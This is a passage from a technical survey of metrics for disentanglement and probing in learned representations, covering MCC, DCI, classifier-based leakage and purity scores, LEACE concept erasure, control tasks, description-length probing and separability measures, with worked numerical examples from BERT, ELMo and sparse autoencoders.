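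MIG falls from about 0.8 to about 0.2 for a perfect encoder as the correlation between factors rises from 0 to 0.99. DCI disentanglement separates clean from mixed codes better, but with ten factors it drops almost to zero for even moderate mixing, so a mixed code can't be told from a useless one. It also falls below 1 for a perfect encoder when one factor determines another, as a city's country determines its continent, because a flexible regressor can use either latent to predict either factor. *R*² is hardly affected by correlation, but it is perfect for any invertible linear mixture, so it cannot detect entanglement.

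When text labels are correlated, such as "news" and "past tense", a latent that mixes the two will correlate well with both, and MCC will be high because the labels co-occur in the sample. Comparing two models on the same sentences doesn't remove the problem, because the correlation narrows the gap between the scores of a good and a bad code.

**Dropped factors.** Next, Joshi and colleagues test encoders that keep only some of ten independent factors, each perfectly. MCC stays at 1.0 even when nine factors are gone, because their implementation averages only over matched pairs, all of which are perfect. Dividing by the number of factors instead, as in the formula above, would give a score of 0.1 with one factor left. Papers that report MCC for codes with fewer dimensions than factors should state which denominator they use.

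Joshi and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how DCI disentanglement changes when an encoder loses factors. In their overview of results, they state that the score is perfect even with nine of ten factors lost, and a proof in their appendix supports this. In their measurements, however, the score falls steadily as the encoder drops factors, roughly in line with the share that remains. For the implementation they used, the measurements have to take precedence.

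The conflict probably comes from how the importances are scaled. The proof assumes that when no latent predicts a factor, all the importances for that factor are close to zero, so the factor drops out of the weighted average. This can happen with a lasso. In a random forest, as Eastwood and Williams describe it, importances are shares of the splits and add up to 1 even if the forest predicts nothing, and the 2022 definition requires every column to add up to 1. A factor missing from the code then keeps its full weight, spread over unrelated latents. If the code keeps five of ten factors and the spread is even, each latent has half of its importance on its own factor and a tenth on each of the five missing ones, which gives a disentanglement of 0.35. With nine factors kept, it is 0.86. These values follow the pattern of the measurements rather than the result of the proof.

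An encoder that drops a factor loses no information if the remaining factors determine it, so its scores should not fall. *R*² and DCI disentanglement do stay close to 1 when the dropped factor is the cube of another. But when the dropped factor depends on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance, both scores fall just as they would if information had been lost. They would also fall for a code that stores subject and tense but has no separate latent for the form of "to be", which subject and tense determine.

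Adding latents to an entangled code can also raise its DCI score. Joshi and colleagues linearly mixed five factors into increasing numbers of latents. Disentanglement was about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor and about 0.80 with 10, although every latent was still a mixture. This may be because some of the many random mixtures happen to lie close to a single factor, and the regressor concentrates its importance on those. With two latents per factor, the scores could still be used to distinguish clean codes from mixed ones correctly.

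MCC errs in the other direction, scoring too low, when a code spreads a factor over several latents that encode only that factor. It was about 0.85 when each factor was encoded by a sine and a cosine, and about 0.65 when each factor had ten latents, each active in only one part of the factor's range. The factors are fully recoverable in both codes, and DCI disentanglement stays near 1.

With four concepts, an activation vector of 4,096 numbers has 1,024 coordinates per concept, and a sparse autoencoder with 64,000 latents has 16,000. Both ratios are far outside the range that Joshi and colleagues tested. If the trend continues, a language model could get a high DCI disentanglement score from the width of the code alone, so an evaluator would need to compare it with a randomly mixed code of the same width.

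MCC can be high even for codes that contain no information. With as many latents as factors and half as many latents as samples, MCC was about 0.83 for random numbers. Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC is unreliable whenever the number of latents exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. The Llama evaluations mentioned earlier far exceed that limit.

Their own theory supports a milder conclusion. The correlation between two unrelated variables in *n* samples has a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. The largest of *m* such correlations is typically around

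√(2 log *m* / *n*)

with the natural logarithm, and this is approximately the floor that MCC inherits when there are many more latents than factors. The number of latents enters only through its logarithm, so what matters is mainly the number of samples and not the ratio *m*/*n*. For 4,096 coordinates and 500 sentences the floor is √(2 × 8.32 / 500), or about 0.18, even though the ratio is above 8.

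The 0.83 comes from a very small sample. Joshi and colleagues list floors of 0.21, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.68 for latent-to-sample ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and all four are consistent with *m* = 10. A ratio of 0.5 then means ten latents and 20 samples. They attribute the gap between the 0.48 floor and 0.83 to approximations that break down in small samples. This explanation seems insufficient, because the largest of the 100 correlations between ten noise latents and ten factors in 20 samples is usually about 0.6, and an average of matched correlations cannot exceed the largest one. The effective sample may have been even smaller than 20.

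For a language model, then, the floor depends mostly on how many sentences have labels:

| Latents | Labelled sentences | Approximate floor for MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.48 |
| 4,096 | 100 | 0.41 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 5,000 | 0.06 |
| 65,536 | 500 | 0.21 |

An MCC of 0.25 on 500 sentences is barely distinguishable from chance. Chance of this kind does not explain an MCC of 0.8, though correlated labels could.

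Sparse autoencoders are an exception, because the formula assumes that chance correlations are roughly normally distributed, which isn't true for latents that are almost always zero. If 5 of 500 sentences have a label, and a latent is active on one of those five and no other sentence, the correlation between the latent and the label is 0.45. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, many may be active on only one or two of the labelled sentences, and some of these will match a rare label by chance. *SharedSAE* guards against this when matching latents between dictionaries by requiring each latent to be active at least ten times.

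DCI also needs to be checked against noise, even when the sample is large. Carbonneau and colleagues applied it to 20,000 samples of pure noise with eight factors and eight latents, and with a lasso both disentanglement and completeness were above 0.3. The regression predicted nothing, but it still assigned a few small weights, and the entropy formula measures only how unevenly the weights are distributed. Informativeness would reveal this, so a DCI disentanglement score is hard to interpret without it. Joshi and colleagues recommend also computing every score on a random code with the same numbers of latents, samples and factors. Researchers have since extended this precaution to sparse autoencoders with random parts.

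## Scores based on what a classifier can predict

A more flexible test than matching single latents to labels divides the representation into two parts, one meant for a concept A and the other for everything else, and trains classifiers on each. If the split is clean, classifiers can predict A only from the first part and another concept B only from the second.

The parts can be separate lists of numbers or subspaces of a single activation vector. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions, so any vector splits into a component inside the subspace and a remainder. In their survey of text autoencoders, Zhang and colleagues describe the ideal as a space with one subspace per factor plus a residual. In this ideal space, changing one factor changes only the component in its own subspace, apart from a small amount of leakage.

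### Style and content vectors

An early use of this test comes from text style transfer, the task of rewriting a sentence in another style while keeping its content. In *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, John, Bahuleyan and Mou (2018) treated sentiment as the style. They trained autoencoders that encoded each review as a style vector of 8 numbers and a content vector of 128, then rebuilt the review from both. They also trained one classifier to predict sentiment from the style vector and another, called the adversary, to predict it from the content vector, while training the encoder to make the adversary's predictions as uncertain as possible. A second pair of classifiers did the same for content, with the two vectors swapped. They approximated content by the words of the review, excluding stopwords and sentiment words.

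They then trained classifiers to predict sentiment from each vector, with these accuracies for a plain and a variational autoencoder:

| Input to the classifier | Yelp, plain | Yelp, variational | Amazon, plain | Amazon, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority guess) | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Content vector | 0.658 | 0.697 | 0.675 | 0.693 |
| Style vector | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.821 | 0.810 |
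| Both | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.819 | 0.810 |

John and colleagues considered the content vector only slightly better than a majority guess at predicting style, and concluded that it does not contain style. That reading is generous, especially for Amazon, where the plain autoencoder's content vector gains 16 points over the majority guess, more than half of the 31 points that both vectors gain together. Positive and negative reviews looked thoroughly mixed in two-dimensional plots of the Yelp content vectors, so a plot can miss style information that a classifier detects.

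The style transfer worked well despite the leakage, so controlling the output evidently doesn't require a content vector free of style information. When John and colleagues swapped in the average style vector of the opposite sentiment, a separate classifier assigned 93 per cent of the variational autoencoder's Yelp outputs to the new sentiment.

The adversary's own accuracy is a poor measure of leakage. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained recurrent networks to predict a tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, while using an adversary to discourage them from encoding the tweeter's race, gender or age. (The race labels came from an earlier model that used location and wording.) In the run for sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0 per cent after 50 passes through the data, close to the 50 per cent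 expected by chance. A new classifier of the same design, trained on the final vectors of the same tweets, reached 56.0 per cent. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7 per cent.

Adversarial training did reduce leakage. Without it, a classifier could recover race 64.5 per cent of the time. For gender, accuracy fell only slightly, from 60.1 to 58.5 per cent. Larger adversaries, heavier weighting and several adversaries at once all reduced leakage further, but none eliminated it. This is probably because the encoder is trained only against the adversary's current state, whereas a new classifier trained on fixed vectors can learn a different pattern. Leakage should therefore be measured with classifiers trained after the representation is final.

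### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

Style-transfer models learn to separate style from content during training, but with a model that is already trained, researchers must first find a subspace for the concept. Naowarat and colleagues estimate this subspace from labelled texts, then train linear probes on it and on the rest of the representation, which gives four measures. RAVEL has related measures, but they require a model that generates text.

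| Measure | What the probe predicts | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention (accuracy) | A from A's subspace | Accuracy on the whole vector | Majority guess |
| Leakage (accuracy) | A from the remainder | Majority guess | Accuracy on the whole vector |
| Purity (error rate) | B from A's subspace | Error of the majority guess | Error on the whole vector |
| Interference (error rate) | B from the remainder | Error on the whole vector | Error of the majority guess |

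Retention and leakage are measured for a single concept, and Naowarat and colleagues call a concept contained if its retention is high and its leakage is low. Purity and interference are measured for a pair of concepts, A and B. Purity is high when A's subspace is useless for predicting B, and interference is low when removing that subspace does not make B harder to predict.

Their experiment on text uses the short biographies labelled by gender and profession. BERT, a language model that fills in masked words, supplies one vector for each biography. Naowarat and colleagues compare several ways of estimating a subspace. Logistic regression takes the weights of an ordinary linear probe as the subspace. LEACE comes from research on concept erasure, which tries to remove a concept from a representation while changing little else. As a baseline, they also use random directions. All figures are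 percentages:

| Subspace for | Estimated by | Retention ↑ | Leakage ↓ | Purity ↑ | Interference ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender | Random directions | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Gender | *Best case* | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
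| Profession | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession | Random directions | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Profession | *Best case* | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

Some retention scores exceed the best case because a probe with fewer inputs can generalise slightly better.

The two gender subspaces have the same retention, so a researcher who measured only retention could mistake either one for the only gender subspace. But removing the subspace found by logistic regression still lets a new probe predict gender with 98.7 per cent accuracy. Removing the one found by LEACE lowers the accuracy to 58.6 per cent, close to the 53.5 per cent from always guessing the majority gender. BERT's vectors evidently encode gender redundantly, so several subspaces can each contain enough information to predict it. Naowarat and colleagues warn that this undermines studies of a concept's geometry, such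 as whether the directions for parts of speech form a hierarchy, because another subspace with equal retention might have a different geometry.

A direction that predicts gender well can be a bad one to remove. Suppose a representation has two coordinates that both average +1 for women and −1 for men, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The best linear probe gives more weight to the less noisy coordinate, with weights (4, 1), and is right about 87 per cent of the time. Removing the direction (4, 1) leaves *x*₁ − 4*x*₂, which averages −3 for women and +3 for men, so a new probe is still right about 65 per cent of the time. Removing (1, 1), the direction in which the two averages differ, leaves *x*₁ − *x*₂, which has the same distribution for both genders.

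For profession, the results also depend on which concept's subspace is tested. The gender subspace looks perfectly disentangled from profession, but it has only one dimension, which could hardly distinguish 28 professions. LEACE's profession subspace has two problems that don't show up in the scores for the gender subspace. A probe on it predicts gender with an error of 26.6 per cent, compared with 46.5 per cent for the majority guess, and erasing it raises the error for gender from 0.9 to 15.1 per cent.

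Random directions predict gender with an error of only 4.6 per cent, so LEACE's profession subspace contains much less gender information than an arbitrary subspace does. Without this baseline, a reader might take the profession subspace's purity score of 26.6 as a sign that BERT stores gender inside profession.

### How LEACE erases a concept

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean vector. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. A linear classifier's average output over a class is its output for the class's mean vector. Replacing the outputs for a class with their average never increases a convex loss, the kind used in ordinary training. If all classes have the same mean, this replacement gives every text the same output, so a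 constant guess does at least as well as the classifier.

To erase a concept it is therefore enough to make the class means equal. Many linear maps do this, and LEACE uses the one that changes the vectors least:

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the mean of all activation vectors. The whitening matrix *W* rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, and *W*⁺ reverses this rescaling. *P* keeps only the directions in which the whitened vectors covary with the labels. The formula thus subtracts the part of *h* that varies with the concept.

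LEACE measures a concept along one direction and subtracts along another. In the two-coordinate example, it measures gender with the weights (4, 1) but subtracts along (1, 1). This explains why, in the results of Naowarat and colleagues, LEACE has the same retention and purity as linear discriminant analysis but the same leakage as a simpler method that removes the directions of covariance without whitening. Linear discriminant analysis is a classical method that also weights coordinates by how clean they are.

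Older erasure methods trained a probe, removed its direction, and repeated this until new probes failed. Belrose and colleagues tested one such method on part-of-speech tags in BERT and found that a classifier still beat the majority guess after 20 rounds, which had removed 360 dimensions. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) argues against treating the number of rounds as the number of dimensions a concept occupies. A reversible change of coordinates loses no information, but it changes the angles between directions and can therefore change the count. For a concept with two values, LEACE always needs only one direction.

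Erasure can also test whether a model uses a concept that a probe can detect. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. With a less careful erasure method, the loss rose to 3.24, so some of that increase came from the method rather than the missing concept. By contrast, in one case in *Refit the Probe* (2026), removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy on parity to 51.4 per cent, where chance was 50, without harming the model's performance.

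### Separate data for the subspace and the probe

LEACE makes the class means equal on the texts used to fit it, but they will differ a little on other texts. In earlier work on erasure, researchers often used the same texts to estimate the subspace and to train the probe, so LEACE had zero leakage by construction. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe at chance on the fitting data is therefore no evidence about new data.

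Naowarat and colleagues use one set of texts to estimate the subspace, a second to train the probes, and a third to test them. The second set shows whether the subspace generalises, and the third shows whether the probes do. Because the sets are separate, LEACE's leakage for gender is 58.6 per cent rather than 53.5. In versions of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, leakage is 68.5 per cent, about a third of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the majority class to the accuracy on the whole vector.

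He and colleagues show that, for a strong signal, LEACE leaves a squared difference between the class means that, measured after whitening, is proportional to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of coordinates and *n* the number of labelled examples used for fitting. A concept measured on a few hundred texts in vectors with thousands of coordinates may therefore leak noticeably even when LEACE is applied correctly.

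Generalisation is harder when the test data contain new values of the concept. In a speech model, Naowarat and colleagues estimated a subspace for speaker identity from 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. Leakage was 54.4 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for a majority guess. Leakage was optimal when they fitted the subspace to the same data as the probes. With 1,172 speakers for fitting, widening the subspace from 40 to 500 dimensions lowered leakage from 39.7 to 6.9 per cent, but purity with respect to speech sounds fell from 89.0 to 30.2. Text also has concepts of this kind, such as the identity of the author, and the same trade-off may apply.

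### Probes that are too strong

A powerful probe can learn a task from its training labels even if the representation barely organises the information. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. The real task was to predict one of 45 part-of-speech tags from the representations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. In the control task, each distinct word had a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. Control-task selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

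A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network did as well as the linear probe on the real tags, but it could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

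Selectivity can rank two layers differently from accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task for removing ambiguity. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so no probe can do better than a simple lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the representation contains nothing relevant to the random labels. Each label depends on the word, so the control task is easier when word identity is easy to read from the representation. Selectivity then reflects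 the representation as well as the probe.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort behind a probe's accuracy instead. Imagine that two people both have the activation vectors but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block of *t*₁ labels without a model, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* classes. Both people then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predicted probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue in this way. The total length is

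*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels of block *i* + 1 | their vectors)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. If a few examples are enough to learn the concept, the code is short.

For example, suppose 1,000 texts are each in one of two tenses, and their labels are sent in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits. If the next two probes give each correct label a probability of 0.9 and then 0.95, the remaining blocks take about 46 and 44 bits, for a total of 190. If another representation gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95, the second block takes about 221 bits and the total is about 366. The final probes are equally good, but tense is harder to learn from the second representation.

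Voita and Titov applied this to the same two tasks on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, but the code for the real tags is much shorter. When Voita and Titov varied the size of the probe, code lengths changed less than accuracies. A second version of the method, which explicitly encodes the probe's weights, led to the same conclusions.

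Even a simple probe may be detecting the wording of a text rather than the concept. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how language models judge the people in short scenarios, compares its probes with control probes trained on shuffled labels and with classifiers that see only short strings of characters from the scenario. If the character strings predict the label as well as the activations do, high accuracy on the activations is weak evidence that the model represents anything more abstract.

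### Probes that are too weak

Linear probes are less prone to memorisation, but they miss information that no weighted sum can recover. Suppose a coordinate is close to 0 for every text in the past tense, and close to either +1 or −1, equally often, for texts in the present. Both tenses average 0, so a linear probe detects no information about tense, but a small network could predict tense perfectly from the coordinate's distance to 0. By the theorem behind LEACE, tense would count as already erased.

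Results on images suggest that this is common. He et al. applied LEACE to the output of four vision models for photographs of faces labelled with attributes such as "smiling". They report AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. On new photographs, linear probes scored 0.538 to 0.554, while small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903. BERT could have a similar gap despite the low leakage that linear probes find, since Naowarat et al. did not use nonlinear probes.

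Stronger probes can reveal such leakage but cannot rule it out. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from predicting a concept without damaging the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation might contain the concept in encrypted form. A leakage score therefore depends on the family of probes, so it makes sense to report one score for linear probes, with their selectivity or code length, and another for a small network.

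### Correlated labels

Probes can also find overlap between two concepts when the overlap exists only in the texts. Suppose 1,000 texts have labels for tense and sentiment, and the labels agree in 80 per cent of them, counting present with positive and past with negative as agreement:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 400 | 100 |
| Past | 100 | 400 |

Suppose one part of the representation records tense perfectly and contains nothing else. A classifier that uses this part to guess "positive" for the present and "negative" for the past is right for 800 of the 1,000 texts. Its error rate of 20 per cent is the purity score of the tense part, and the best possible score is 50 per cent. If a probe on the whole vector has an error rate of 5 per cent for sentiment, the tense part appears to contain two-thirds of the available information about sentiment. This result comes from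 the correlation between tense and sentiment in the sample, and it would disappear in a sample where the two were uncorrelated.

He and colleagues calculate how well one binary label predicts another on its own. The highest AUROC it can reach is

½ + |β|/2

where β is the difference between how often the first label is positive when the second is positive and how often it is when the second is negative. In the example, β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8. If a probe exceeds the ceiling, the representation must contain something about the second concept beyond what the first label reveals. A probe below the ceiling does not show the opposite, because it may be using other information, and using it badly.

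One remedy is to test within groups. Among the 500 texts in the past tense, a part that encodes only tense has the same value every time, so it cannot rank the positive texts above the negative ones and AUROC is 0.5. Accuracy within the group is still 80 per cent, but always guessing the majority label achieves the same. Another remedy is to keep 100 texts from each cell of the table, which lowers the accuracy to 50 per cent but discards 600 texts.

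Correlated labels also affect erasure. Let *t* be +1 for the present and −1 for the past, let *s* be +1 for positive and −1 for negative, and suppose that the representation is (*t*, *s*). Deleting the first coordinate leaves *s*, which contains information about tense only through its correlation with sentiment. LEACE must remove that correlation too, and it does so by mixing tense into *s*, leaving the equivalent of *s* − 0.6*t*. This number is 0.4 in the present and 1.6 in the past for positive texts, and −1.6 and −0.4 for negative texts. Both tenses now average 0, as the theorem requires, but anyone who knows a text's sentiment can determine its tense exactly from this number.

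He and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two binary labels correlate, a representation can hide one of them from linear probes both overall and within each group of the other only if it loses all linear information about the other label. They demonstrate the problem on chest X-rays, where the diagnosis is a collapsed lung and the label to erase is the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, the best attack on the tube label had an AUROC of 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886 set by the diagnosis, so by that comparison nothing had leaked. Within each diagnosis, however, an attack reached 0.771. Their variant of LEACE, which removes only the differences within each group, leaked about as much but did about a quarter as much damage to linear prediction of the diagnosis.

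The biographies show signs of the same problem. For people in the same profession, Belrose and colleagues measured how much more often a classifier identifies the profession correctly for one gender than for the other. Erasing gender with LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

Such overlap can also come from the model itself, because training on correlated data can make a model more entangled. Elazar and Goldberg trained some of their networks on tweets in which the task label and the protected attribute agreed 80 per cent of the time. They trained and tested the classifiers that tried to recover the attribute on balanced tweets, so that predicting the task label would not help. The classifiers recovered race from the sentiment network 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 64.5 per cent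 for a network trained on balanced data.

The probe itself can also pick up a correlated attribute when its training texts are unbalanced. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) found that probes gave weight to other features even in a set-up designed to favour the concept. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) examined this in two large language models with pairs such as occupation and gender. In three of the four settings, some probes were several times more sensitive to the correlated attribute than others of equivalent accuracy. Higher accuracy went with more sensitivity in some settings and less in others, so accuracy doesn't show which probes are least sensitive. Klein recommends choosing between probes with a test that uses labels for the correlated attribute. Choosing this way reduced sensitivity wherever it was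 a problem, with a small loss of accuracy.

### Accuracy and chance levels

For sentiment, an accuracy of 60 per cent is no better than always guessing the most common class in the Yelp reviews, but 9 points better in the Amazon reviews. For the 28 professions, always guessing the most common one is right 30.0 per cent of the time, whereas any guess would be right 3.6 per cent of the time if the professions were equally common. One remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, which puts chance at 50 per cent for any two-valued concept. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses this measure.

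Another option is to rescale each score between its worst and best cases. For leakage, one can divide the gain in accuracy over the majority guess by the gain from using the whole vector. By this measure, logistic regression leaks 99 per cent of the available information about gender and 76 per cent of that about profession in the BERT results, while LEACE leaks 11 per cent for gender and none for profession. These percentages are easier to compare than the raw accuracies, but Naowarat and colleagues caution that majority baselines do not fully remove the difference between tasks with few and many classes. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes a similar objection to comparing probes for different concepts, and proposes predicting the activations from the labelled features instead of the reverse.

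Rescaling also fails when the whole vector carries little information about the concept, because the denominator is close to zero. The raw scores are misleading in that case too. A vector of pure noise has ideal leakage and purity because no probe can predict any concept from any part of it. Only the probe accuracy on the whole vector distinguishes it from a well-organised representation.

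## Scores based on the separability of activations

Instead of training a probe to predict a concept, one can measure how far apart the activations for its different values lie. Researchers call this separability, but they use the word for three different properties. Suppose the concept is tense. Past and present are linearly separable if a flat boundary through activation space leaves all the past-tense texts on one side and all the present-tense texts on the other. They form separate clusters if the texts in each tense lie close together and far from those in the other. And a single neuron separates them if its activations are distributed differently in the two tenses. ("Neuron" here means one coordinate of an activation vector or one latent of a sparse autoencoder.)

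### Linear boundaries

Linear separability became a disentanglement score in work on image generators. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which maps a vector of random numbers *z* to an intermediate vector *w* and then generates a face from *w*. Karras and colleagues wanted to show that *w* is less entangled than *z*, but existing scores needed an encoder that turns images into codes, and their baseline generator had none.

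They generated 200,000 faces and had classifiers label each one for 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the face is male or female. For each attribute they discarded the half of the faces about which the classifier was least confident, then fitted a linear boundary to the remaining vectors. The conditional entropy *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty about the attribute *Y* that remains once one knows the side *X* of the boundary. The score is

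exp(Σᵢ *H*(*Y*ᵢ|*X*ᵢ))

summed over the 40 attributes, so 1 is perfect and higher values are worse. The traditional generator scored 10.78 and the full StyleGAN 3.79. The exponential makes this gap look large. If the entropies are in nats, they average 0.059 per attribute for the first generator and 0.033 for the second.

The score depended more on the choice of vector than on the choice of generator. When Karras and colleagues put a mapping network in front of the traditional generator, *z* scored 170.29 and *w* scored 6.52.

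Discarding the uncertain half of the faces makes every generator look more separable. *InterFaceGAN* (2020) found linear boundaries in an older face generator that were over 95 per cent accurate on its validation set, compared with over 75 per cent on the entire set, so a separability figure can depend heavily on which samples it includes.

A more basic problem is that the score never compares the boundaries with each other. If one boundary separated both men from women and short hair from long, both attributes could have an entropy of 0, even though changing one would also change the other. The same can happen in language models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats two concepts as entangled whenever their directions are not at right angles, because moving along one direction then also changes the other concept. It cites a case in which steering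 towards positive sentiment made a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

For language models, linear separability usually means the accuracy of a linear probe, which has to be checked against controls. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) adds a "linear separability gap", which is the control-task selectivity of a small neural network minus that of a linear probe. Like the *R*² of a probe on the whole code, the accuracy and the gap cannot detect linear mixing.

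### Clusters

Cluster measures are stricter about shape. The silhouette score compares each point's average distance *a* to its own group with its average distance *b* to the nearest other group:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The silhouette score is close to 1 for tight, distant groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. The Davies–Bouldin index compares the spread within groups with the distance between their centres, and lower values are better. LatentVerse, the tool for biomedical embeddings, reports both as tests of "clusterability", separately from its disentanglement scores. Alafrange and colleagues checked them on simulated vectors with 64 features and five classes. The silhouette score was 0.89 for clearly separated classes and 0.01 for classes unrelated to the vectors.

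However, a linear boundary can separate two classes perfectly even when their silhouette score is only 0.01. Suppose one coordinate is about +1 in the past tense and −1 in the present, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 99 other coordinates contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A boundary on the first coordinate separates the tenses without error. But the typical distance between two texts is about 14.07 within a tense and 14.21 across tenses, so the silhouette score is about 0.01. Activation vectors have thousands of coordinates that vary for reasons unrelated to any one concept, so one should expect them to cluster weakly.

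*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) traces how seven concepts become separable across the layers of 35 language models. It uses a related measure, the distance between class means divided by the spread within classes. This ratio often peaks at several layers, which a search for the single best layer would miss. But it need not rise with linear separability either. In the example with 99 noisy coordinates, the means are 2 apart and the total spread is about 10, so the ratio is 0.2.

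Cluster measures are also hard to compare between representations of different widths. *Data-Centric Neuromotor Interfaces for Portable Human-Machine Interaction* (2026) found that, when recognising gestures from muscle signals, some set-ups with more channels had higher classification accuracy but a worse Davies–Bouldin index. Dividing the index by the fifth root of the number of channels raised its *R*² with accuracy from 0.76 to 0.985. That correction is empirical, and nothing suggests it would carry over to a comparison between a language model and a sparse autoencoder many times as wide.

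The main limitation of these measures for disentanglement is that they use only distances, which rotation doesn't change. They would give the same score to a code with one factor per coordinate and to that code rotated by 45 degrees. Only measures computed on single neurons depend on the choice of axes.

### The distributions of a single neuron

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, proposed such a measure to test whether sparse autoencoders have fewer polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. They began with a simpler count, listing the 80 neurons with the highest average activation for each concept and calculating what share of all the listed neurons appeared on every list. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and about 18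 per cent in a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 latents. The published version (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) repeated the count with four other cut-offs, and the sparse autoencoders always had less overlap.

An overlap count treats all shared neurons alike. A neuron that is always at 200 for nouns and 100 for verbs may appear on both lists, even though the part of speech can be determined exactly from its value. Base models are especially likely to have such neurons. In one plot of Gemma's activations on news articles, a coordinate ranges from about 120 to 240 across the topics, so it would rank high for every topic whether or not it distinguished between them.

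The concept separability score therefore uses the whole distribution of a neuron's activations. It takes four steps:

1. For each of *k* concepts, estimate the distribution *f*ᵢ of the neuron's activations on texts or words with that label.
2. Average the distributions to get a mixture *M*, and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of its parts: JSD = *H*(*M*) − (1/*k*) Σᵢ *H*(*f*ᵢ).
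3. Take the square root and divide by its largest possible value: *D* = √JSD / √(log₂ *k*).
4. Average *D* over all neurons in the layer to get the score *S*.

If all of a neuron's activations belong to one concept, the third step is replaced by a rule that sets *D* to 1.

Here are two neurons and two concepts, with activations sorted into two bins, "low" and "high":

| Neuron | Concept 1 (low, high) | Concept 2 (low, high) | *H*(*M*) | Average entropy | JSD | *D* |
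|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1 bit | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.17 |

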